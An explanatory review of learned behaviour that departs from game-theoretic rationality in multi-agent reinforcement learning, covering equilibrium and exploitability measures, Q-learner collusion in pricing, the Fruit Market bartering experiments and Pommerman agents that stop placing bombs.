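# Learned behaviour that departs from rational play in multi-agent reinforcement learning

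## What rational play means and how a departure from it is measured

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several programs, called agents, in a shared environment where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each attempt, and shifts towards whatever has earned more. Researchers have trained players of poker and Go this way, as well as simulated traders and language models that bargain over prices. The agents do not always behave as game theory predicts for the same environment. In one simulated market they stop making offers, and pricing algorithms have learned to keep their prices high without being told to. Calling such behaviour irrational requires an account of what a rational agent would have done, and game theory supplies more than one.

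### Several learners in one environment

In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proposed the Markov game as a model for this kind of training. A Markov game has a set of states and, for each agent, a set of actions. At every step all the agents choose at once. Their joint action and the current state determine a separate reward for each agent and fix the probabilities of the state that comes next. Each agent aims to maximise the expected value of

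r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is its own reward t steps from now. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count; at γ = 0 only the present step matters. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes.

The simplest way to train several agents is to give each one a method designed for a single agent and let it treat the others as part of its environment. This is independent learning. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used it with Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. The entry is an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking a in s and choosing the best-looking actions afterwards. After each step the agent changes one entry:

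Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0, an entry of 3 drops to 2.7 after a step with zero reward, and no other entry changes. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest entry. Occasionally it explores by picking an action at random, so that it can try actions that do not currently look best and learn what reward they bring.

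Policy-gradient methods need no such table. They adjust the parameters θ of the policy itself, for instance the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises expected reward J fastest:

θ ← θ + η ∇J(θ)

with η as the step size. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, build their analysis of markets run by learning programs on gradient ascent of this form. In a game, J also depends on the policies of the other agents, so the slope that an agent climbs changes whenever they do.

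### Best response and equilibrium

A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most, given the other agents' policies. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

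In a standard prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. An agent facing a defector earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Cooperation is therefore a dominated action, one that earns less than some other action whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others. When the game is played once, the only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to defect.

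The same comparison yields a measure of distance from equilibrium. If both players cooperate, each could switch to defection and earn 5 instead of 3, so each forgoes 2. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) defines the total exploitability of a joint policy π as the sum of these forgone gains:

Σᵢ [max uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)]

where uᵢ is agent i's expected payoff, π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of the others, and the maximum runs over every policy πᵢ′ that agent i could adopt. Mutual cooperation scores 4 and mutual defection 0. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the score is 1, because the cooperator could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 and the defector cannot improve on 5. The measure concerns incentives only. Mutual defection, with its perfect score, leaves the players 2 between them, while mutual cooperation leaves them 6.

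Repetition changes the analysis because an agent can base its choice on what happened before. Suppose the same two players meet indefinitely with γ = 0.9, and both follow grim trigger, a policy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting for ever. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Defecting brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which comes to 14. Cooperation is now equilibrium play, as it is for any γ of at least one half. Yet two players who always defect, and earn 10 each, are also in equilibrium. Results known as folk theorems show that if agents are patient enough, almost any average payoff above what each could secure for itself against hostile opponents can arise in some equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues cite versions by Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian for players with limited memory, which is the relevant case for programs that observe only the last few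 rounds.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium is a stricter standard. It is a Nash equilibrium that remains one from every point in the game, which rules out threats no one would carry out. For example, two players using tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action, are in Nash equilibrium at γ = 0.9. But if one defects once and the other retaliates as its policy requires, their payoffs alternate between 5 and 0, which is worth 26.3 to the retaliator. Ignoring the defection would restore cooperation and be worth 30, so although the threat of retaliation deters defection, a player would do better not to carry it out. Grim trigger passes the stricter test because both players defect for ever after a defection, and each is then playing a best response to the other.

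Behaviour is irrational only relative to a stated benchmark, which has to specify the game, the discount factor, what the agents can remember and which equilibrium concept applies. For example, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is irrational if the game lasts one round but can be rational if the game is repeated.

### Outcomes that are easy to confuse

Some surprising behaviour is one of several possible equilibria. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), Q-learners that remember the last round can settle on several different policies. If their initial Q-values are high enough, they move from always defecting to Pavlov, a policy that cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same move and defects otherwise. The outcome therefore depends on the starting values, which are not part of the game's rules. *Equilibrium stability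 as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) studies the same selection problem through the fixed points of the expected learning dynamics.

A learning artefact is a stable learned behaviour that is not a best response and exists because of how the agents learn. An example would be two agents that keep cooperating in a long series of unconnected one-shot dilemmas, each forgoing a payoff gain of 2 every time. Stability alone does not identify an artefact, because, as *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows, Q-learners can settle on steady high prices that may or may not fit equilibrium incentives. Calvano and colleagues likewise distinguish high prices that equilibrium strategies support from high prices that result from a failure to optimise.

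Mutual defection is individually rational but bad for the group. Free-riding, or benefiting from a sacrifice that others make while making none oneself, often has this structure. When a group of agents stops contributing, each may be doing the best it can, or training may have left them stuck. The test is whether a single agent could gain by contributing again while the others carried on as before.

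### Why training may stop short of equilibrium

A Q-learner alone in an environment converges to an optimal policy if it keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate slowly enough. The proof also requires the environment to stay fixed, and other learners break that condition. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes the result as a moving target, because the best response to the others shifts as they adapt. Littman had already called training two Q-learners simultaneously "not mathematically justified" and warned that both tend to stop learning too early.

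Exploration usually fades during training as well. In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, an agent acts at random at time t with probability e^(−βt), where β is a small positive constant. Once that probability is close to zero, the agent visits only the states that the group's current strategies produce. If an entry in its table is too low because of early bad luck, or was learned while its rivals were still acting at random, it then stays wrong. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) connects this to self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent's beliefs are correct about everything it encounters but untested about everything else. Such play can last indefinitely without being a best response to what the others would actually do.

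Learning can also fail to settle. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that leans towards rock gives its opponent a reason to lean towards paper, which favours scissors, which favours rock again. Bichler and colleagues review work in which learning dynamics cycle or become chaotic. They also discuss "no-regret" algorithms, whose long-run average payoff matches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. The play of these algorithms converges only to a set of outcomes that is wider than the set of Nash equilibria and can include dominated strategies.

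*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that in some games no learning dynamics can converge to the Nash equilibria. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the proof relies on a game with coincidences in its payoffs and on a demanding definition of convergence. Without those conditions, convergent dynamics do exist, but the ones they construct are intractable to compute under standard assumptions of complexity theory. No known learning rule is both tractable to compute at every step and guaranteed to reach equilibrium in every game. Guarantees do exist for particular classes of games, including two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and potential games, where a single common function captures every player's incentives.

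Kang (2026) proves in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that agents which learn to predict their opponents and respond well to those predictions eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The proof excludes some games and assumes that the agents' initial beliefs do not rule out their opponents' actual strategies. Agents that predict only the next move reach just an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma would mean defection.

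### Two ways to measure the departure

Theory rarely predicts where training will end, so researchers test the agents afterwards. They switch off learning and exploration, then check whether any agent could do better by changing its policy. With the other agents' policies fixed, this is a single-agent problem, which researchers can solve exactly in a small game. To check for Nash equilibrium, Calvano and colleagues compare the learned policy with the exact best response in the states that play reaches. To check for subgame perfection, they make the same comparison in all states.

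In larger games, researchers usually train a new agent against the frozen ones instead. Littman did this in 1994 with a miniature soccer game on a grid of 20 squares. An agent trained by Q-learning against another Q-learner won 99.5 per cent of its completed games against a random opponent and 76.3 per cent against a hand-written one, but none against a challenger trained specifically to beat it. Its policy was deterministic, and every deterministic attack in that game has a perfect defence.

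*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to large games by adding search. A trained challenger gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because it may miss the best reply. Against a poker policy that always calls, the paper's challenger found 69 per cent of the available gain. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), challengers earned about 1.0 per round against an early version of an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker and about 0.25 against later versions. The drop suggests that the policy improved, though part of it could be because the later versions' weaknesses were harder to find.

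Best-response training measures how much an agent could gain, but not how the others would react to a departure. That reaction matters most where cooperation or high prices might depend on a threat, and the forced-deviation test measures it. Calvano and colleagues let play settle, made one agent depart from its usual action for a single period, and then returned it to its learned policy, while the other agent followed its own policy throughout. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) run the test on two copies of the same market with the same random draws, so that any difference between the copies comes from the deviation, apart from small computational noise. They record how the rival responds and whether the deviation is profitable.

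Both measurements are easy to do by hand for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The figures below are one agent's discounted totals at γ = 0.9, starting from the pair's settled play.

| Policy of both agents | Total if nothing changes | Gain from a best response | Rival's reaction to one forced deviation | Gain from the forced deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 20 | None | 2 |
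| Pavlov | 30 | 1.1 | Defects once | 0.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 0 | Defects every second round | −3.7 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 0 | Defects for ever | −16 |
| Always defect | 10 | 0 | None | −1 |

The four cooperating pairs behave identically until something disturbs them, but only two are in equilibrium. In the Pavlov pair, the rival retaliates so mildly that deviating still raises the deviator's payoff, so retaliation and the gain from deviating need to be checked separately. Whether a pair is in equilibrium also depends on the payoffs. The Pavlov pair would be in equilibrium if the payoff for mutual cooperation were 3.5 instead of 3.

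Tran and Yu acknowledge that testing a one-period deviation can miss a policy that punishes only large or persistent cheating. The test can also make play look more rational than it is, because an agent that loses by deviating once may still gain from a longer plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested a one-period price cut and computed exact best responses for 1,024 frozen pairs of Q-learning price-setters. The price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of the pairs, but an exact best response would have raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average.

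## Farmers in a simulated market that stop making offers

Fruit Market is a simulated world in which agents grow, trade and eat apples and bananas. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues used it in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) to study whether agents with no initial knowledge of economics can learn to barter. In the standard version they do, and their prices respond to the abundance of fruit much as they would in textbook economics. In a variant where agents could accept each other's offers directly, half of the population stopped making offers, and the other half earned considerably more.

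### The market and its rules

Five apple farmers and five banana farmers spend each episode of 1,000 time steps on a grid scattered with fruit trees. Any farmer can pick and eat either fruit, but each type of farmer is good at harvesting one and prefers to eat the other.

| | Chance per step of picking apples | Chance per step of picking bananas | Reward for eating an apple | Reward for eating a banana |
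|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Apple farmer** | 100% | 5% | 1 | 8 |
| **Banana farmer** | 5% | 100% | 8 | 1 |

A successful harvest yields two fruit, and the tree then takes 50 steps to ripen again. A farmer loses 0.25 reward for each tile it walks and 1 for each step it stands in water. After 30 steps without eating, it also loses 1 per step until it eats. An apple farmer waiting at a ripe banana tree needs 20 steps on average to pick two bananas, while a banana farmer picks them in one step. Both kinds of farmer therefore do best if they harvest the fruit they are good at picking and swap.

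To trade, a farmer posts an offer, such as two apples for one banana. The farmer can offer one to three of one fruit for one to three of the other, which makes 18 possible offers, nine in each direction. Everyone within four tiles can see the offer, which stays in place until the farmer trades, cancels it, replaces it or no longer has the fruit to honour it.

Two offers are compatible if each farmer gives at least as much as the other requests. When two farmers with compatible offers come within four tiles of each other, the environment swaps the fruit automatically, using the smallest quantities that satisfy both. For example, if one farmer offers two apples for one banana and another offers one banana for one apple, they swap one for one. If several partners are available, the environment picks the most generous, so a farmer can win trades from its competitors by offering more.

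Johanson and colleagues trained 16 agents, eight in each role, and drew ten of them at random for every episode. Each agent had its own neural network and learned only from its own rewards, using V-MPO, a method related to policy gradients. The agents trained for an average of 800 million steps each, or about 800,000 episodes.

### What counts as rational trade

The rules do not determine a single correct price. Many different prices could persist once a population had adopted them, because every available price earns a farmer more than eating its own crop. An apple farmer earns 1 by eating an apple. If it sells three apples for one banana, the worst price that the 18 offers allow, it earns 8/3, or about 2.7, per apple. It earns 8 per apple at one banana per apple, and 24 at three bananas per apple. The same is true in reverse for banana farmers.

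The rational benchmark here comes from supply and demand. Johanson and colleagues trained separate populations with different numbers of trees and compared the prices that emerged. When apple and banana trees were equally common, the two roles were symmetric, so the expected price was one banana per apple. The agents settled on that price, mostly trading three apples for three bananas, and both roles earned about 1,000 per episode. When apple trees were twice as common, the usual trade became three apples for two bananas.

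The agents did not pass every test of this kind. When the researchers multiplied the banana farmers' reward for eating apples by as much as five, the farmers should have outbid each other for apples, but neither the price nor the production of apples rose. In a summary on DeepMind's website, Johanson and colleagues nonetheless wrote that the agents learn to make "economically rational decisions". That description applies only to the market with offers, and it means that the agents' behaviour broadly agreed with textbook predictions. The researchers did not check whether each agent was playing a best response.

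In another experiment, a stall at the centre of the map always bought and sold at one fixed price. Seven populations were trained with that price set between a third of a banana and three bananas per apple. Each population adopted the stall's price, even though its members could trade with each other at other prices. Prices returned to about one banana per apple only when the stall stood well outside the area where trees grow.

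### Adding a way to accept offers

In the standard market, the environment determines who trades with whom and how much fruit changes hands. Johanson and colleagues added two actions, "Buy Apple" and "Buy Banana", to give the agents more of that control. A farmer that chooses "Buy Banana" immediately trades with whichever farmer within four tiles is offering the most bananas per apple, as long as the buyer has enough apples for the trade.

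The researchers tried this in two forms. In the mixed form, compatible offers still led to automatic swaps, but agents could also trade by accepting an offer. In the accept-only form, fruit changed hands only when an agent accepted an offer. All 18 offers remained available to both roles in both forms.

Trade and total reward increased in both forms, but the gains were very uneven. These are the results with equally common trees:

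| | Offers only | With accept actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Who makes offers** | Both roles | Banana farmers |
| **Main offers at the end** | 3 apples for 3 bananas, and the reverse | 1 banana for 2 apples; 2 bananas for 2 apples |
| **Bananas per apple** | 1 | 0.83 |
| **Apple farmer's reward** | About 1,000 | Just over 1,000 |
| **Banana farmer's reward** | About 1,000 | Almost 1,500 |

Apple farmers briefly tried making offers, then stopped making any and only accepted offers. Nothing in the rules gives banana farmers an advantage.

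The price of 0.83 is an average over the two offers that banana farmers used. Suppose a fraction x of exchanges took place at half a banana per apple and the rest at one banana per apple. Then

0.5x + 1(1 − x) = 0.83

which gives x = 0.34. In about a third of exchanges, then, apple farmers sold at half price. Because "Buy Banana" always selects the best offer within reach, the apple farmers in those exchanges had no better offer nearby. They took the poor one instead of waiting or walking on.

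Every banana farmer used both offers. Johanson and colleagues suspect that this was a form of competition, since demanding two apples for one banana brings a better price, while the even offer wins the trade when another banana farmer is demanding more. Mixing the two could make sense for sellers that face a rival only some of the time. The researchers did not check whether a farmer's choice of offer depended on who was nearby.

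Average reward across the two roles rose from about 1,000 to about 1,250, and nearly all of the increase went to the banana farmers. The price explains only part of the gap between the roles. For each apple sold at 0.83 bananas, the banana farmer gains an apple worth 8 and the apple farmer gains bananas worth 6.6, a difference of about 20 per cent, but the actual difference in reward was roughly twice that. The rest may be because apple farmers walked further or ended episodes with more unsold fruit, but the researchers give no breakdown of reward for this experiment.

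### The pattern in 14 populations

To test whether the result was a fluke, Johanson and colleagues trained 14 populations with the mixed form of the market. In seven, they varied the number of apple trees from a fifth of the usual number to five times that number, and in the other seven they did the same for banana trees. In all 14, one role ended up making all the offers while the other only accepted. Which role made the offers depended strongly on which fruit was scarcer.

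| | Populations | Apple farmers made the offers | Banana farmers made the offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Apples scarcer** | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| **Equally common** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Bananas scarcer** | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The producers of the scarcer fruit made the offers in 11 of the 12 unequal populations. In 10 of the 14 populations, the agents that made offers used two or three different ones, as the banana farmers had in the first experiment.

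The researchers then compared each population's average price with the price in a population that had the same trees but no accept actions. In all 14 comparisons, the price with accept actions was better for the side that made the offers. Scarcity alone cannot explain this, because the supply of fruit was the same in both populations. The price also favoured the side making the offers in the table's one exception, where apple trees were half as common as usual but the banana farmers made the offers. The price of apples was lower there than in the matching population without accept actions.

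Each population was trained only once. Johanson and colleagues say they would not be surprised if repeating a run gave a price one step higher or lower. A shift in the same direction in all 14 runs is much harder to attribute to chance, since it would happen about once in 16,000 attempts if both directions were equally likely.

The accept actions also disrupted the relation between price and production. When bananas become more common, banana farmers can pay more for apples, which should lead apple farmers to grow and sell more of them. Without accept actions, the results roughly followed this pattern, though production responded only weakly. With accept actions, the supply curve bent backwards. In the three populations with the most banana trees, apples sold at a higher price, but apple farmers produced and sold fewer of them.

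Apple farmers made the offers in all three populations. Sellers who can set prices often sell less at a higher price, so the bend may be another effect of one-sided offers. The researchers did not test this, and they conclude only that the accept actions have effects beyond the shift in price.

### Why one side stops making offers

Johanson and colleagues think accepting is easier to learn. Once some agents have begun to trade, another agent can join in by choosing the correct one of two accept actions, and the reward comes quickly. To trade by making offers, it has to find one that fits the prices others are using, out of 18 possible offers. The exchange may also come several steps after the offer, which makes credit assignment harder.

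On this account, the agents that learn to accept offers settle into doing so while the other side is still adjusting its offers. The other side then learns that it can demand more and still find buyers, so the agents that converged first end up with worse terms. The researchers point to a similar outcome in the two-player negotiation experiments of Cao and colleagues and of Noukhovitch and colleagues.

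The explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not vary how fast either role learned. One test would be to slow the training of apple farmers and see whether they then become the side that makes offers. The effect of scarcity also needs explaining. Farmers whose fruit is common probably have some to trade more often, which would give them more chances to try accepting and could make them learn faster. This is a guess, and no experiment has separated it from other effects of scarcity in this market.

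The design of the accept action may matter as much as the speed of learning. In the market with offers only, an apple farmer that offers two apples for two bananas turns down anything worse. A banana farmer that demands two apples for one banana gets no trade from it, and so has a reason to improve its offer. The accept action, "Buy Banana", sets no limit on the price. To hold out for better terms, an apple farmer has to learn to look at the offers around it and do nothing when all of them are poor.

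This could put acceptors at a disadvantage even if both roles learned equally fast. Johanson and colleagues describe the benefit of making offers as a first-mover advantage, which disappears when both sides have to make offers. Giving the accept action a minimum price would help show how much of the effect comes from that action's design.

### Whether the acceptors were free-riding or irrational

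The apple farmers leave it to others to make offers and end up with a bad price. Free-riding is a poor description of this behaviour, because accepting an offer takes up a time step, just as posting one does, and the farmers that posted the offers were the ones that profited.

It is harder to judge whether the apple farmers' behaviour was irrational. They earned no less than apple farmers in the market without accept actions, but accepting offers was not necessarily a best response. Johanson and colleagues point out that a lone apple farmer in the mixed market could have made offers and traded successfully without any change by the banana farmers.

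The matching rules partly show whether it would have earned more. The table shows what an apple farmer with enough fruit would receive from a banana farmer with each of the two usual offers in place.

| Apple farmer's action | Banana farmer offers 1 banana for 2 apples | Banana farmer offers 2 bananas for 2 apples |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | 1 banana for 2 apples | 2 bananas for 2 apples |
| **Offer 2 apples for 1 banana** | 1 banana for 2 apples | 1 banana for 2 apples |
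| **Offer 2 apples for 2 bananas** | No trade | 2 bananas for 2 apples |
| **Offer 1 apple for 1 banana** | No trade | No trade |

The apple farmer cannot get a better deal by making an offer than by accepting one. Even an offer of one apple for one banana fails, because both banana farmers want two apples. An offer that asked for more would succeed only if a banana farmer accepted it, and in the mixed market the banana farmers did not use their accept actions. In the accept-only form, a lone apple farmer would probably do even worse by making offers, because every trade requires someone to accept and the banana farmers had seen almost no offers from apple farmers since early in training.

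An apple farmer might still gain by refusing a poor offer. Two apples bring in 8 at the poor price and 16 at the even one, so refusing is better if the farmer can sell those apples at the even price later without missing other trades. If it has more apples than it can sell, or if banana farmers are hard to find, it should accept the poor offer. About two thirds of exchanges took place at the even price, so better offers cannot have been rare, but that does not show how long a farmer would have had to wait for one.

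Johanson and colleagues did not test whether the convention is an equilibrium, so this is unknown. Training one new apple farmer to best-respond to the other agents, with their policies held fixed, could answer the question. If the convention is an equilibrium, training selected one of at least two, since in some populations the apple farmers made the offers and the banana farmers accepted them. If an apple farmer could earn more by refusing poor offers, the acceptors' behaviour would be an artefact of learning.

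The researchers also compare this kind of two-player bargaining to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Accepting any positive share is therefore rational. The comparison fits Fruit Market only loosely, because an apple farmer that refuses one offer can look for another, and the banana farmers compete for its apples. If there were only one banana farmer and its customers accepted any offer, it would do best to demand three apples for one banana, the harshest terms available. When apple and banana trees were equally common, the banana farmers settled on milder terms. Competition may have held them back, or the apple farmers may have refused the harshest offers.

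### How long the pattern lasted, and later work

The one-sided convention lasted until the end of training. It did not arise when both sides had to make offers to trade. In that version, each role kept offers open for just under 600 steps per episode. But the two versions involved separate populations, each trained from scratch. The researchers did not remove the accept actions from a population that had already stopped making offers, so there is no evidence on whether those agents would have resumed making them.

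Johanson and colleagues left the accept actions out of their main experiments because of these results. They suggest trying a stricter version in which a farmer has to accept the offer of a particular partner, such as the closest one. The environment would then no longer help farmers find the best price, but this version would probably be harder to learn.

The public version of Fruit Market appeared in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of environments for testing multi-agent learning. Agents in this version trade by making offers and have no separate action for accepting them, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to add one. One test scenario places a single apple farmer among 11 trained agents that have already settled on a price, and another does the same with a banana farmer. If the 11 agents came from a population with accept actions, the first scenario would be close to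 the missing best-response test.

The documentation for *Fruit Market*, a later adaptation, also describes a market with offers only and includes a warning about "market freezes", in which players wait near potential partners but never post matching offers. This would be more complete passivity than the one-sided convention, where trade increased. In some other variants that Johanson and colleagues tested, the agents never learned to trade.

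*Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) describes a simulation in which agents trade without making offers. Four agents collect two kinds of food, fruit and greens, during the day and gather around a campfire at night to avoid a penalty for being in the dark. They earn a reward of 1 per step while eating both kinds of food and 0.1 while eating only one. An agent can put down half a unit of food or pick up whatever is on its square. In four of the five main training runs, the agents formed pairs that traded by standing a square apart, each putting down some food and then swapping places.

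Garbus and Pollack then ran a form of forced-deviation test, in which they took control of one agent at a time and made it cheat its partner. Sometimes the agent put food down and took it back once the partner had put down its own, and sometimes it tried to grab the partner's food without giving any. In every pair, the partner protected its food and withdrew the offer. The strength of this defence surprised the researchers, because losing half a unit lowers an agent's reward by only about 0.5, while completing an exchange raises it by about 4.5.

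These agents learned to refuse a bad deal, which the apple farmers often failed to do. The comparison has limits, because the same partners meet at the campfire night after night, and a deal there takes several moves, so an agent has time to back out. An apple farmer that chooses "Buy Banana" completes the trade in one step. The agents also defended themselves much better against partners than against outsiders. When Garbus and Pollack sent an agent to steal from the other pair, it took food from seven of the eight pairs.

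In the fifth run, one agent profited from trade between two others without giving anything in return. Two agents had ended up sharing a patch of fruit, and a third had a patch of greens to itself. The agent with the greens regularly left some on the ground for one of the fruit gatherers, then traded with the other. When Garbus and Pollack took control and withheld the gift, the agent that usually received it moved into the squares the other two needed for their exchange, where it could reach the traded fruit before the agent with the greens did. The gift apparently kept it from interfering. The researchers did not calculate whether the giver could have earned more with another policy.

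## Useful actions that agents give up early: trading fruit and placing bombs

The apple farmers that stopped making offers still traded, because they accepted offers from banana farmers. In some other versions of Fruit Market, the farmers made almost no trades, although every farmer would have earned more by trading. Similarly, in Pommerman, a video game that researchers use to test learning agents, agents commonly learn never to place a bomb, even though bombs are the only weapon in the game.

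A trade offer earns a farmer nothing unless the farmer still has fruit to sell and a nearby partner makes a compatible offer. A bomb is likely to kill the player that placed it unless that player knows how to get away. An agent that tries either action early in training therefore tends to get a poor result, and training makes the action rarer. This leads to an exploration failure, in which the agent gives up the action before learning the skill that would have made it worthwhile.

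### Why farmers without hunger do not trade

In the standard market, farmers lose reward if they go too long without eating. Johanson and colleagues removed this penalty and trained a new population. These farmers did almost no trading, and their total reward was well below that of the standard population. This was surprising because the penalty can only lower a farmer's reward, and farmers in the standard market soon learned to avoid nearly all of it.

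The researchers considered two explanations. The first is that farmers eat their fruit too soon. Eating brings an immediate reward, so training reinforces it, and a farmer with no fruit learns nothing from making an offer. To discover trading, two farmers of different kinds would have to keep some fruit at the same time, meet, and happen to make compatible offers. The second explanation is that farmers pick the wrong fruit. An apple farmer much prefers eating bananas, so it may spend its time at banana trees, even though it picks bananas slowly, and have no apples to trade.

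The population's behaviour fitted both explanations. Farmers carried less than one fruit of each kind on average, and apple farmers harvested mostly bananas. To separate the two explanations, Johanson and colleagues trained a third population, again without the hunger penalty, in which farmers could harvest only the fruit they were good at picking. These farmers should also have failed to trade if early eating were the whole explanation, but should have traded as readily as farmers in the standard market if the whole explanation were growing the wrong fruit.

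Trade emerged, but later than in the standard market. For roughly the first 30 million steps of training, the farmers ate their crop almost as soon as they picked it. Then they began to carry fruit around, and trade started at about the same time. The researchers concluded that both explanations contribute.

Hunger gives a farmer a reason to grow food that it can pick reliably and to keep a reserve, which it can then experiment with. The hunger penalty stayed in place throughout training but affected rewards mainly at the beginning. The researchers did not remove it from a population that was already trading. If they had, trade would probably have continued, because each farmer was by then earning more by selling its crop than it could by eating it.

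The farmers in the population without trade may each have been acting rationally. An offer that nobody answers earns nothing, so a single farmer could not have gained by making offers while the others carried on as before. The absence of trade may have been a Nash equilibrium, though one that left everybody worse off.

Another experiment supports the idea that farmers struggle to learn to trade because their partners are learning at the same time. When Johanson and colleagues raised the penalty for walking from 0.25 to 1 per tile, trade between farmers largely disappeared. Farmers facing the higher penalty did learn to trade consistently with a stall that stayed in one place and offered a fixed rate. Trade could therefore still be worth the walk, but farmers rarely discovered this when their partners were moving around and still learning.

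### Other ways to trade

The 18 ready-made offers and the automatic swaps help the agents a lot. Johanson and colleagues tried several alternatives that left more for the agents to work out.

| Way of trading | What a farmer has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Give** | Hand a fruit to the nearest farmer and hope for one in return | Use fell to zero |
| **Drop** | Put a fruit on the ground and hope that a partner does the same | Use fell to zero |
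| **Step-by-step offers** | Build an offer by adding or removing one fruit at a time | Trade in 4 of 14 populations |
| **Exact-match offers** | Make the precise reverse of a partner's offer | Trade in 10 of 14 populations |

Agents briefly tried giving and dropping, then stopped. In the short run, a farmer that has just dropped an apple does best to pick it up and eat it. If it leaves the apple there, another farmer can take it without giving anything in return. Refusing to give is also a sensible response to partners that never repay, so a farmer that stopped using these actions was not necessarily making a mistake. Garbus and Pollack, however, trained agents that did learn to trade by putting food on the ground, in a world where the same partners met at a campfire every night.

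Step-by-step offers are safer because the environment still swaps the fruit, but offering three apples for three bananas takes six actions instead of one. When both fruits were equally common, the agents learned to make these offers and to enter the fruit they wanted first, so that a half-finished offer could never commit them to a worse deal than they intended. They made about half as many exchanges as agents with ready-made offers and earned about three quarters as much.

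In the 14 populations with different numbers of trees, trade emerged only where the two fruits were equally common or one was twice as common as the other. It did not emerge when one fruit was three or five times as common as usual, so a shortage of fruit cannot fully explain why agents failed to trade. Where agents did trade, the price stayed near one banana per apple regardless of the number of trees.

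Whether agents learned to trade also depended on the learning algorithm. The main experiments used V-MPO. When Johanson and colleagues trained 16 agents with A2C, an older method related to policy gradients, the agents did not learn to trade and their total reward was negative. Eight of the 16 never scored better than −970 per episode, which is the score of an agent that never moves or eats.

These eight agents not only failed to trade but also stood still and starved. That cannot be a best response, because a farmer can pick and eat fruit without help. Walking reduces reward immediately and food comes later, which may be why the agents stayed where they were, but the researchers did not test this. In earlier versions of the market, with smaller maps and fewer possible offers, A2C agents usually did trade, though intermittently, sometimes stopping for hundreds of episodes before starting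 again.

### Why Pommerman agents stop placing bombs

*Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version of the console game Bomberman for research on multi-agent learning. Four players start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board and play either individually or in two teams. At each step a player can move, wait or place a bomb. The bomb explodes ten steps later and destroys wooden walls and players within its reach, including the one that placed it. The last player or team alive wins.

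Wooden walls separate the players at the start, so an agent usually has to place bombs to leave its corner. Resnick and colleagues warned that agents can still learn never to place bombs, because this keeps them from blowing themselves up.

Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how dangerous bombs are to a beginner by counting every path a player could take if it placed a bomb and then acted at random until the explosion. The player ends up in the flames about 40 per cent of the time from typical starting positions, and 16 per cent of the time on an empty board, which is the best case. In the worst case, a long corridor, only one of the 5⁹ (about two million) possible move sequences is safe.

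A player may need to place eight bombs to reach its opponents. If each bomb kills it with probability x, independently of the others, it survives k bombs with probability (1 − x)ᵏ. For eight bombs this gives

0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017 at a risk of 40 per cent per bomb

0.84⁸ ≈ 0.25 at a risk of 16 per cent per bomb

A beginner moving at random would thus survive its own bomb about one time in 60 from a typical position, and only one time in four in the best case, which does not occur in a real game. Survival alone brings no reward, because the reward for winning comes only when all the opponents are dead. A skilled player can usually walk away from its own bomb, but an agent has to place many bombs to learn how.

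The best evidence that agents give up bombing, rather than never discovering it, comes from Meisheri, Shelke and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a neural network to copy SimpleAgent, the rule-based player supplied with the game, using records of 50,000 games. The network therefore placed bombs from the start of reinforcement learning. They then trained it for another 100,000 games with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. It stopped placing bombs altogether, even to break wooden walls, so it never left its own quarter of the board. Most of its wins came from opponents blowing themselves up or from its teammate killing them.

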